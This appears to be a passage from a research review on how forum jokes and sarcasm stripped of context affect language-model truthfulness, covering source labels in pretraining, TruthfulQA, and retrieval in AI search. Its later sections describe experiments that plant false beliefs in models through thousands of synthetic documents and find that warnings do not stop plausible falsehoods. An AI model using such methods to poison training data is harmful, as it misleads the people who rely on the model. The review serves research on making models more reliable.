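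The labels still had an effect after the cooldown. Without worked examples in the prompt, MeCo scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA. When Gao and colleagues put the address of the trivia site factmonster.com before each question, the score rose to 60.9, and with boards.4chan.org it fell to 53.6. Most of the 7.3-point gap between the two addresses therefore comes from the trivia site raising the score. That site's pages look like quiz questions, so the label may have helped the model with the test's format as much as with the facts.

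A source label can also influence a model trained without labels, because web addresses occur in ordinary text. Putting the invented address www.factcheckfun.com before the questions raised MeCo's TruthfulQA score by 1.6 points and the standard model's by 1.9.

### How much one truthfulness score can show

The rise on TruthfulQA from 35.2 to 38.5 is the MeCo result that bears most directly on repeating false claims. The benchmark has about 800 questions, so 3.3 points amount to some 26 of them. If each answer counts as right or wrong, a score near 37 percent has a standard error of

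√(0.37 × 0.63 / 800) ≈ 1.7 points

The standard error for the difference between two models is √2 times as large, or 2.4 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 4.7 points either way. The gain of 3.3 points is smaller than that, but the margin is too wide because it treats the two scores as independent, when both models answered the same questions. If their results differed on fewer than about 23 percent of the questions, the gain would pass the usual test of significance. Gao and colleagues do not report that percentage.

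This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Two training runs with the same recipe can also differ by chance, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate this variation, they finished the standard model's training three times, using different text for the last 10 percent each time. The TruthfulQA scores ranged from 34.7 to 35.5, but runs that didn't share the first 90 percent of training would probably differ more.

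The other runs are a better check:

| Model and training text | TruthfulQA without labels | TruthfulQA with MeCo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 | −1.3 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 | +3.3 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 | +2.2 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 | +7.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 | −1.7 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.2 |

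Labels raised the score on all three collections at 1.6 billion parameters, and the gain on C4 is too large for the choice of questions to explain. The score fell slightly at every other size. The average change over the six comparisons is 1.6 points, but the changes vary so much that the true average could well be zero.

In the main experiment, MeCo also led at all nine checkpoints from 32 billion tokens onward, by 2.2 to 3.8 points. The lead therefore did not depend on measuring at the last checkpoint, though all nine checkpoints come from the same pair of runs.

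A higher TruthfulQA score may not mean a better model. The standard model's score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 at the end, while its average over all ten tests rose from 48.7 to 55.7. The highest TruthfulQA score in the first table belongs to the run without a cooldown, which had by far the worst average. A model that has learned little may also have learned few popular misconceptions. In the main run, one labeled model beat one unlabeled model on this benchmark, but that does not show that source labels make models more truthful. More data or better-selected data gave nearly the same score without labels.

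### When the prompt is too short

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested several kinds of labels by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Instead of a cooldown, they left the label empty for a random 10 percent of the text throughout training. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Neither quality scores nor labels combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats sped up training.

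Training with web addresses helped more when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, the labeled model averaged 47.8 on nine tests and the standard model 46.7. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. MeCo's main results all come from tests with five examples.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on an artificial language. The researchers generated strings of symbols from 32 related grammars. Each grammar was defined by five two-way choices, and a label could reveal none, one, three or all five. Half of the training strings had labels and half had blanks in their place. They then gave each model the beginnings of new strings, without labels, and checked whether its continuations were grammatical. The table shows the percentage of grammatical continuations.

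| Decisions revealed in training | Start of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Given only the first five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. With more symbols, labels that revealed one or three decisions raised scores by a few points, while full labels made little difference.

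The equation for two sources explains why. To continue an unlabeled text, a model has to work out the source from the text so far and predict what that source would produce next. Training with labels makes the second task easier to practice but gives the model less practice at the first, because the label already identifies the source. Higuchi and colleagues tested this by trying to identify the grammar from the models' internal states. After five symbols, they did little better than chance for models trained with detailed labels. After 50 or 100 symbols, these models had closed most of the gap with the model trained without labels.

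This matters for forum text because people's questions are short. A search such as "cheese not sticking to pizza" contains almost nothing to identify a community. If the grammar results carry over, a model that learned with subreddit labels and then receives a bare question could be worse at working out what kind of source should answer it. However, an artificial language with 32 grammars is very different from web text, and real models do not collapse like this. Fan and colleagues' labeled model was still 0.2 points ahead without examples. Higuchi and colleagues did not try a cooldown, which might restore some of the missing practice. A company that controls the prompt can avoid the problem by adding a suitable label.

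### Fine and coarse labels

The two teams that worked with real web pages disagree on two points. Gao and colleagues found that topic labels worked as well as addresses, while Fan and colleagues found that topic labels had no effect. Fan and colleagues also trained a model with the MeCo recipe, and it did no better than standard training, averaging 46.7 with five examples and 46.2 with none. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may be responsible. Another possible reason is that FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that a classifier rated as educational, so its sources differ less and labels add less information. Since the disputed effect is only about one point, chance may also explain part of the disagreement.

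A follow-up study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), largely settles the disagreement over topics. It compared coarse and fine versions of the same labels. The coarse quality score had three levels, because the corpus excluded everything below 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the fine score had about ten times as many. For topics, the coarse version used the 576 combinations from the first study, and the fine version used a language model's free-form description of each page, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

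| Label in front of the text | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 |

Of the labels, only the fine ones helped. The five blank tokens in the last row were the same for every document and so contained no information about it, yet they gave nearly half the gain of a full address. Fan and colleagues found that the model used these tokens differently for documents of high and low quality, so it had apparently learned to sort documents with them by itself. Part of a label's benefit may therefore come from the extra tokens and not from the information in the label.

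Fan and colleagues also tried putting labels after the text, where a "/s" appears in a comment, so that the model has to predict the label from the document. Here the coarse quality score worked better than the fine one, 47.1 against 46.8. They suspect that the model with fine scores focused too much on predicting them. A "/s" is about as coarse as a label can be, so keeping it at the end may help a model learn to recognize sarcasm. This extrapolates from quality scores, since the study didn't train a model on sarcasm labels.

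### Results from 2026

These models are all small by current standards; the largest in a controlled comparison has 8 billion parameters. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters in total, that trained with labels for content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, it also learned to predict the labels. After that, the developers left the label tokens out of the loss, as in MeCo. They evidently considered the labels worth including, but the controlled pretraining comparisons in the paper's appendix concern the model's attention mechanism and don't show how much the labels contribute to its performance.

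In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether source labels in training text help a model change its answer when the prompt names a different country, which is close to what a forum label would need to achieve. The questions had a different right answer in each country, such as which agency publishes census figures. One set of models trained on news articles labeled with web address, country and continent, and the other trained on the same articles without labels. At 1 billion parameters, the labeled model switched correctly on 7.8 percent of question pairs and the unlabeled one on 6.0 percent. At 3 billion, the figures were 24.1 and 21.4 percent.

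Training with labels thus helped the models match answers to countries. But most of their ability to switch answers came from model size and from naming the country in the prompt, since the unlabeled 3-billion-parameter model did far better than the labeled 1-billion-parameter model.

The published result closest to a test of forum labels comes from *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026). *KoCo* used a small language model to label each web page by source type, content type and how long the information would stay valid, then continued training the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on 8 billion tokens with these labels. On TruthfulQA, the trained model scored 36.6 with no label in the prompt, 35.4 with a label for a short-lived discussion on reddit.com, 35.1 with one for an opinion on 4chan.org, and 40.4 with one for an official FAQ.

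Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned which kinds of sources are reliable. Their evidence is weak, though other researchers have tested the idea more directly. With the Reddit label, the model answered about ten fewer questions correctly, which is well within the sampling error. The FAQ label produced a larger gain, but an FAQ consists of questions and answers, just like the test. A label for official documents, with the same content type and lifespan as the FAQ label, gave only 37.9. The 2.5-point difference between these two official sources suggests that format matters at least as much as reliability.

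Li and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, with mixed results on TruthfulQA. With 300 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, the labeled model scored 48.3 and the standard one 43.4, but with 600 million parameters, the labeled model scored 43.5 and the standard one 49.6.

### One label for all of Reddit

A domain label works well for some forums. Many Stack Exchange communities have their own domains, so math.stackexchange.com and askubuntu.com would get separate labels in MeCo. But Reddit keeps all its communities on one domain, so a careful answer in r/AskHistorians and a parody in r/shittyaskscience would both start with "URL: www.reddit.com", and the label would not help tell them apart.

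With only this label, a model trained on the earlier mix of technical and joke comments could at best learn the average accuracy of the two communities.

*KoCo*'s labels have the same weakness. They group forums under "Community", and none of the eleven content types is humor or satire. A well-made parody of a science answer would probably count as instruction or discussion.

The full address of a Reddit thread usually contains the subreddit's name and often a shortened version of the thread's title, so including it would restore two of the things that flattening removes. For a comment stored as a separate document, the title might be the only remaining trace of the question. Fan and colleagues noticed that the last part of a web address often briefly summarizes the page, and their model learned to copy words from it. This lowered the training loss, but the last part of the address by itself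 raised test scores only slightly.

Neither comparison of domains with full addresses can show what this would do for forums. Full addresses scored higher than domains by 0.1 points in Gao and colleagues' experiment and by 0.5 in Fan and colleagues'. In DCLM, www.reddit.com accounts for 0.063 percent of documents, so even a large improvement in how a model handles Reddit would hardly change an average over general benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, full addresses did worse than domains, 35.6 against 38.5, though that is a single run with the sampling error described above.

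A pipeline that works from Reddit records could copy the subreddit's name from each record to the front of the document, without needing the web address. A ten-token label would add only about 4 percent to the length of the average Reddit document in Dolma.

CTRL shows that developers can train a model with subreddit names as labels, but its purpose was to control the kind of text the model wrote. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here compared subreddit labels with domain labels, or used Reddit scores or irony markers as labels. Their quality scores are only loosely comparable to Reddit scores, because a classifier computed them from a page's wording rather than from readers' votes.

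A source label can also change the style of a model's answer without making the answer accurate. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues had a model complete the sentence "Paris is known for" after different web addresses. After reddit.com, the model wrote a chatty answer about a community of people who act out scenes from French films. After the address of a medical news site, it wrote soberly about the city's medical discoveries, but its list included insulin, which was discovered in Canada, and the X-ray, which was discovered in Germany. A test of subreddit labels would therefore have to check the claims in a model's answers as well as their tone.

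Scores would be harder to use as labels than subreddit names because their meaning depends on the community, so the model would need both labels. In Fan and colleagues' first study, adding a coarse quality score to the address lowered the average from 47.8 to 46.1, below the unlabeled model's average. Combining the address with fine-grained scores sped up early training but brought no gain by the end.

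A thread also contains many comments with different scores, so a single label at the top can't describe them all. Castillo and colleagues' model receives a new description for each segment of 128 tokens, and Korbak and colleagues also labeled segments instead of whole documents. Either approach could give each comment its own label.

For sarcasm, a pipeline could move the "/s" from the end of a comment to the front. Labeling every comment without a marker "sincere" would mislabel most of the sarcasm on the site. A more accurate label would be "unknown", which Gao and colleagues used for rare websites in one experiment.

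## What models come to believe from labelled and unlabelled sources

For a forum joke to make a trained model less truthful, four things have to happen:

1. The training text includes a false joke.
2. No cue in the text marks it as a joke.
3. The model learns the claim, and not only the style of the joke.
4. The model asserts the claim in an ordinary answer to a serious question.

Pipelines such as Dolma's clearly allow the first two. Researchers have tested the last two by planting invented facts in training text, sometimes with a label describing the source. In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it treats the claim as true when answering related questions. None of these experiments trains one model on forum threads with their context and another on the same threads without it, so they test flattening only indirectly. MeCo's gain on TruthfulQA is also inconclusive, since it appeared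 at only one model size.

### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, invented two sources, one reliable and one unreliable. They fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, by training the finished model further on a smaller set of text about 4,000 famous people and other named entities. Most of the names were replaced with meaningless aliases. Each "definition" stated which entity an alias stood for and began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that marked the source. Separate questions and answers gave facts about each alias. These facts always fitted the definitions with the reliable tag and never fitted those with the unreliable tag. For example, if a reliable definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, another document would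 say that xyz was a queen.

In a second round, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no facts to check them against. It still answered questions about those aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions. Because the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned their reliability from the first round.

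The model also relied too much on the tags. When the good tag marked true definitions and the bad tag marked false ones only 95 percent of the time, the model learned false definitions with the good tag more readily than true ones with the bad tag.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency with more natural labels. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also repeated one of the two descriptions without naming an outlet, to show which outlet was right. They then asked the model about the other 20.

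| How often TechNews had been right | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model thus almost always favored a source that was right three times in four. If subreddit labels worked this way, a model would learn to favor a good technical community over a joke community, but it would also repeat most of the good community's mistakes. The test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model act on the more reliable description, the early results were inconclusive.

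Both experiments depend on a label that recurs across many documents, and on other text that confirms or contradicts some of those documents. A flattened forum corpus has no such label, so the model may detect that one comment about encryption is wrong but can't connect the mistake to other comments from the same community.

The position of the label also matters. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the word order, the tag affected learning if it came before the person's name. When it came last, the effect disappeared on one test and was weaker on another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, put the names of invented newspapers at the beginning or end of short biographies. The model's internal states separated reliable newspapers from unreliable ones only when the names came at the beginning. This is further reason to doubt that a "/s" at the end of a comment stops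 a model from learning the claim before it.

Li and colleagues also tested a label that resembles a forum score. Every biography began with "According to Global News" and a volume number, and volumes below 1,000 differed from those above in how often they agreed with the rest of the training text. The model learned to prefer the volumes that usually agreed, although no single number identified them. A model could perhaps learn similarly that comments above a certain score are more reliable, if they really are. It would also need the community's name, as the earlier comparison of joke and technical communities showed.

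There are reasons for caution about all these results. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their data as toy datasets, and they couldn't explain why the model, when asked directly which person an alias stood for, did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one. The tags also had less effect when the model processed more examples before each update, though its overall performance fell too. However, the effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

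### Judging a source by its style

Even without a label, a text's style may affect how much weight a model gives its claims. Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. One version might read like a newspaper and the other like a social media post. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on both versions, then checked which one it assigned a higher probability.

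The model favored the newspaper version over the social media version 60.7 percent of the time, the newspaper version over one in the style of a novel 63.9 percent of the time, and correct spelling over misspelled text 59.5 percent of the time. Much of the preference for newspapers over social media came from birth dates, for which the model chose the newspaper version 77.6 percent of the time, compared with only 52.5 percent for employers. Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size, chose the newspaper version 77.3 percent of the time, and the preference increased with size in the Pythia models tested.

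This preference is mildly reassuring for ordinary forum jokes, because slang and misspellings would count against the claim. But it would favor a parody of expert advice, or a joke that another model had rewritten in textbook style, as could happen when a pipeline turns Reddit comments into quiz questions. Correcting the spelling in a bad comment may also make a model more likely to believe it.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose a broader explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Web text comes from many writers, and those who tend to be truthful may share features such as a formal tone. A model that learns to recognize this group, which the paper calls a truthful persona, can continue a text as one of its members would.

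They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A simple classifier used Alpaca's internal state after a question, before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 reached about 65 percent, better than guessing but far from reliable. Whether Alpaca answered truthfully therefore depended partly on something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption.

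In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by four invented speakers, with the speaker's name at the start of each equation. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol might mean addition to one speaker and subtraction to another. In one dataset, two speakers used each operator's true meaning at least 80 percent of the time, while the other two used it at most 20 percent of the time. In the other, each speaker was truthful about different operators, so no speaker was generally trustworthy.

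The classifier predicted truthful answers better for models trained on the first dataset. These models also gave the true answer more often when the named speaker was more truthful. Results from the second dataset varied widely. A label is evidently most useful when its source is consistently good or bad, which favors labelling text by subreddit over using a single label for all of reddit.com.

### Training on documents marked as false

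A pipeline could also keep a joke and state that it is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how deeply models absorb planted facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents about one false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The 24 planted facts ranged from plausible news to "egregious" falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube instead of an inverse square.

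When the documents carried no warnings, the model learned most of the plausible falsehoods and applied them in other contexts. For example, a model trained on documents that gave 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes (the real figure is 350°F) could use the wrong figure when writing code for a smart oven.

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious falsehoods but made little or no difference to the more plausible ones. The model readily identified the documents as false when asked about them, but it didn't apply this ability while training on them.

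One change that did work for every kind of fact was training the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When Slocum and colleagues later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the facts. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Conversations that included only a notice that the facts were false did not have this effect, and the instruction to pretend worked only partly when it came before ordinary documents.

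These results suggest that a simple "this is a joke" label would work poorly in pretraining, which mostly uses documents. They also suggest that the label would help least with jokes that sound plausible to outsiders. Eating glue contradicts common knowledge, so a warning might have made a model less likely to believe that advice. A deadpan comment with a wrong oven temperature or an invented drug interaction would be more like the falsehoods that models believed despite the notices.

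The comparison with forums is limited because Slocum and colleagues wrote thousands of consistent, detailed documents about each fact, while most forum jokes appear once or a few times. The model had also already finished its original training, so it had no chance to learn from billions of pages what such a notice usually implies.

Source tags may have worked in the other experiments because Krasheninnikov and colleagues and Berglund and colleagues included text that confirmed or contradicted each source, so the model could learn whether a tag marked a reliable one. The notices in *Believe It or Not* labeled the documents as false, but nothing else in the fine-tuning text gave the correct facts. If this explanation is right, keeping the replies that correct a joke could matter as much as labeling the joke.

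*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that repeating a label strengthens its effect. The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, placing a tag that contained the relevant fact before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that tag as true. The rate of belief kept rising as they added more training facts, though on some tests it stayed below the rate achieved by training on a single fact. Teaching a model to doubt text with a forum label may be harder than teaching it to believe tagged facts, as this experiment did.

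### What TruthfulQA measures

TruthfulQA is the usual test of whether models repeat falsehoods from their training text. Its questions, such as whether blood type affects personality, cover misconceptions, superstitions, conspiracy theories and similar topics. Joshi and colleagues used a version in which the model writes an answer and a grader decides whether it is truthful. The MeCo experiments used a multiple-choice version, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

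Lin and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2021 and found that larger models repeated more of these falsehoods. A larger model is better at predicting its training text, and that text includes popular errors. The finding applies to models of that time, most of which had little training beyond predicting text.

Joshi and colleagues showed how much later training can change the result. They fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts.

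| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, graded by a model | TruthfulQA, graded by people | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The figures are shares of truthful answers. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly switched the model to a truthful persona, since the test questions had little factual overlap with the training questions. Training on a quarter as many examples worked about as well. But the gain on the other set of misconceptions was only 5 points, and each score had a margin of error of more than 10 points. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore come from habits that suit the benchmark. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is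 often correct.

Scores have since risen well above Alpaca's. In *ConflictScore* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b scored about 85 when it revised its answers using retrieved documents. The retrieved text makes this a different test from the 2021 one, but the old pattern does not predict how a current assistant behaves.

TruthfulQA is also a poor test of whether a model repeats jokes as fact. Its questions cover errors that many people believe, but hardly anyone believes joke advice such as adding glue to pizza. A model could score perfectly and still repeat a joke from an obscure thread. Removing all satire from the training text might leave the score unchanged, because the common misconceptions would still be there.

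*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, comes closer. It includes pairs of questions and satirical answers, asks a model the questions seriously, and checks whether the model presents the satirical answers as fact. In one pair, the satirical answer gives yoga as the second leading cause of death in the United States. The model passes if it corrects a false premise or makes clear that it is joking. This tests the final step, in which a model repeats a learned joke as an ordinary answer. To trace a failure to flattening, a researcher would also need to know whether the joke was in the training text and what surrounded it there.

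### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Some pipelines use votes to choose training text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how training on popular short posts affects a model. They took posts from Twitter (now X) and called a post junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than a combined 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. They then trained four language models on 1.2 million tokens of either junk or control posts, followed by instruction tuning.

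Xing and colleagues also sorted posts by content, using GPT-4o mini to separate sensational, misleading or superficial posts from thoughtful and accurate ones. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, they also tested popularity and length separately. The table gives the difference in points between the model trained on junk posts and the one trained on control posts.

| How the researchers chose the junk | Science reasoning | Use of long texts | Risk score for harmful requests |
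|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Short | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular and short | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |
| Poor content | −8.9 | −7.6 | +0.6 |

Popularity had the largest effect on reasoning, but length mattered more for long texts and safety. Choosing posts by content had the smallest effect throughout. The safety figure in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because the control posts had already raised the risk score from 61.4 to 83.8.

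However, the models saw only the text of the posts, not the number of likes, so popularity can have affected them only through the content and style of popular posts. The experiment therefore shows that likes were a sign of something harmful in the posts that GPT-4o mini's judgment of quality had missed.

The study also didn't measure whether the models repeated false claims. Xing and colleagues examined wrong answers to the science questions and found that the most common problem was answering without reasoning first. This accounted for 84 percent of failures after training on popular short posts. The models had apparently learned to answer briefly, which is different from learning that a joke is true.

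The result also doesn't show that Dolma's minimum score of 3 for Reddit comments is a mistake. Xing and colleagues compared posts with more than 500 reactions to posts with none, and Dolma's 500-character minimum excludes short comments anyway. The result would be more concerning for a pipeline that favored the highest-scoring one-liners.

### Why lost context may do little harm

A model might recognize many jokes without labels. The preference for formal writing and the results on personas support this, since both suggest that models connect style with reliability. If a model learns a joke as part of a joking style, it may never repeat the joke when answering a serious question. The experiment in which a model learned to pretend shows that a model can keep what it learns this way separate from its serious answers. But that experiment required an explicit instruction, and a parody that sounds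 serious has no change of style for a model to detect.

True statements elsewhere may also outweigh the joke. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models prefer the truth when both versions are equally common. The training text contained every mathematics problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then calculated

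share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program writing the errors could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

The models filtered out random errors better than most systematic ones. With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent for a model with 86 million parameters, while smaller models did not favor correct solutions. When the errors for each type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every model size, slightly below half because the wrong solutions were shorter. The models did favor correct solutions over those following one other consistent false rule, so consistency alone doesn't determine the outcome.

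By analogy, a single odd comment about glue should have little influence beside thousands of normal pizza recipes. A joke is more dangerous when hundreds of people repeat it in the same form, or when few serious pages discuss its subject, as with eating rocks. Li and colleagues also found that the model came to prefer the novel style when nine neutral biographies supported the novel-style version for every one that supported the newspaper version. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition can likewise override a model's preference for credible sources among passages in its prompt.

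Finally, developers train models further before releasing them. Alpaca's improvement shows that this training can suppress falsehoods the developers never mention, but it may not remove them. In the brain rot study, Llama 3 remained about 17 points below its original level in science reasoning even after ten times as much instruction training as before, although that was damage to a skill and not a false belief.

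Slocum and colleagues told models with planted false beliefs that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. This weakened the beliefs only slightly. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more room to reason made almost no difference. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile, so a belief absorbed from a joke as absurd as the glue recipe may be fragile too. But a model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, even though it identified the error when asked to criticize a text containing it. A developer who only asks the model whether a joke's claim is true could therefore miss that the model uses the claim when giving advice.

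## Choosing which forum comments to retrieve

An AI search system can repeat a forum joke that wasn't in its model's training data, because it fetches text each time someone asks a question. It has to narrow millions of comments to a handful, and it can lose information about a comment's community or thread at several points in that process.

### From a question to a few comments

The system usually starts by rewriting the question as one or more search queries. It then looks these up in an index, a prepared catalog of everything it can return. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) attributes most of the variation in which pages AI answers cite to this retrieval step, before the model writes anything.

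Meta's *Modernizing the Facebook Groups Search to Unlock the Power of Community Knowledge* (2026) describes a design with two indexes. A keyword index finds posts that share words with the query. An embedding index finds posts with a similar meaning. For this, a model with 200 million parameters converts the query into a list of numbers, called a vector, and compares it with vectors computed in advance for the posts. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

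cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Here *q* is the query's vector and *p* is the post's, and a value near 1 means the two texts are about nearly the same thing. A search for "small individual cakes with frosting" can therefore find posts about cupcakes. But the measure doesn't capture whether a post is serious, so a joke about cheese sliding off pizza can match a question about it as well as real advice does.

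Before indexing, a system often cuts long pages into passages, because one vector can't represent a long discussion well. If every comment becomes its own passage, a comment like "Works every time" contains nothing that would match a question about baking soda. If passages have a fixed length, a cut may separate a joke from the reply that shows it was a joke. Repeating the subreddit's name and the thread's title at the top of each passage would restore some of the context while adding only a few words.

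A system can also index only the opening posts. *Learning to Rank at Reddit* (2024), a set of slides by a Reddit search engineer, outlines a future embedding index of each post's title and body. With an index like this, the system finds threads first and chooses comments in a later step.

Next, a ranking model merges the candidates and orders them. Meta trains its ranking model on clicks, shares and comments, all of which a good joke can attract. Meta also uses a language model to grade search results, but the grades Meta describes measure relevance, not truth or sincerity.

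Finally, the answering model receives the top passages and cites some of them. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved. If an answer cites a joke, an outsider can't tell whether the system also retrieved the reply that corrected it.

A case from December 2025 shows how satire can get through all these steps. Hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box, a search for the winner returned an AI Overview stating that Paul had won. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, named Paul as the winner. No serious page could name a winner yet, so the satirical post may have been the best match for the question.

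### How often AI answers cite forums

How often AI search cites forums depends heavily on the system and the questions. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. Reddit accounted for 0.87 percent of the citations, or about one for every 14 overviews. Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar sites made up 14.2 percent of the citations, compared with 49.9 percent of the links on the first page of ordinary results. Just over half of the searches were about sports, so these figures may not hold for the household and health questions that people often take to forums.

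Reddit was more prominent in a test that the start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Reddit was the fourth most cited source and Facebook the second, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of the Times article. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which covers several AI search engines, reports that social media sites, including Reddit and YouTube, received 8.8 percent of the citations that went to the 25 most cited domains.

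In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 1,000 advice questions from Reddit posts to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Only 18 of the models' 4,932 citations were to Reddit.

Oumi judged 91 percent of the overviews correct in February 2026, up from 85 percent in October 2025. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The linked pages did not fully support 56 percent of the correct overviews, up from 37 percent in October.

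Xu and colleagues split their overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of them. They left Reddit and other social sites out of this check because their software couldn't reliably fetch the pages. If the excluded pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5 percent.

Neither test therefore gives an error rate for answers that rely on forums. The closest figures are for Facebook, which the overviews in Oumi's test cited in 7 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Even that small difference may arise because hard questions have fewer good sources.

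### The audit of Reddit Answers

Goyal and colleagues mainly study Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search. It retrieves posts and comments from across the site and combines them into one answer with short quotations. Each quotation shows the name of its subreddit and links to the original comment.

The researchers chose 20 subreddits where people ask for advice or support on money, health, law, technology, work and relationships. Ten were large (median 3.5 million subscribers) and ten were smaller (median 210,000). They took 500 posts per subreddit from a year of posts and had a language model rewrite each one as a short question. They submitted all 10,000 questions three times and collected every thread that the 30,000 answers listed as a source. This gave them 337,690 threads with 14.68 million comments from 8,590 communities.

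When questions from the large subreddits were repeated, the two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 42 percent of the time. For the smaller subreddits, the figure was 25 percent. The answers were usually almost identical when the posts were the same, but almost never when the posts differed. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews also vary between runs, and more than ordinary search results do. A bad comment can therefore appear in one person's answer but not another's, and a single test search can easily miss it.

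A typical answer drew on about seven communities. Only about one in six retrieved posts came from the subreddit where the question originally appeared. For questions from the smaller subreddits, roughly two thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones. A question asked in a specialist community may therefore get its answer from a general one with different rules.

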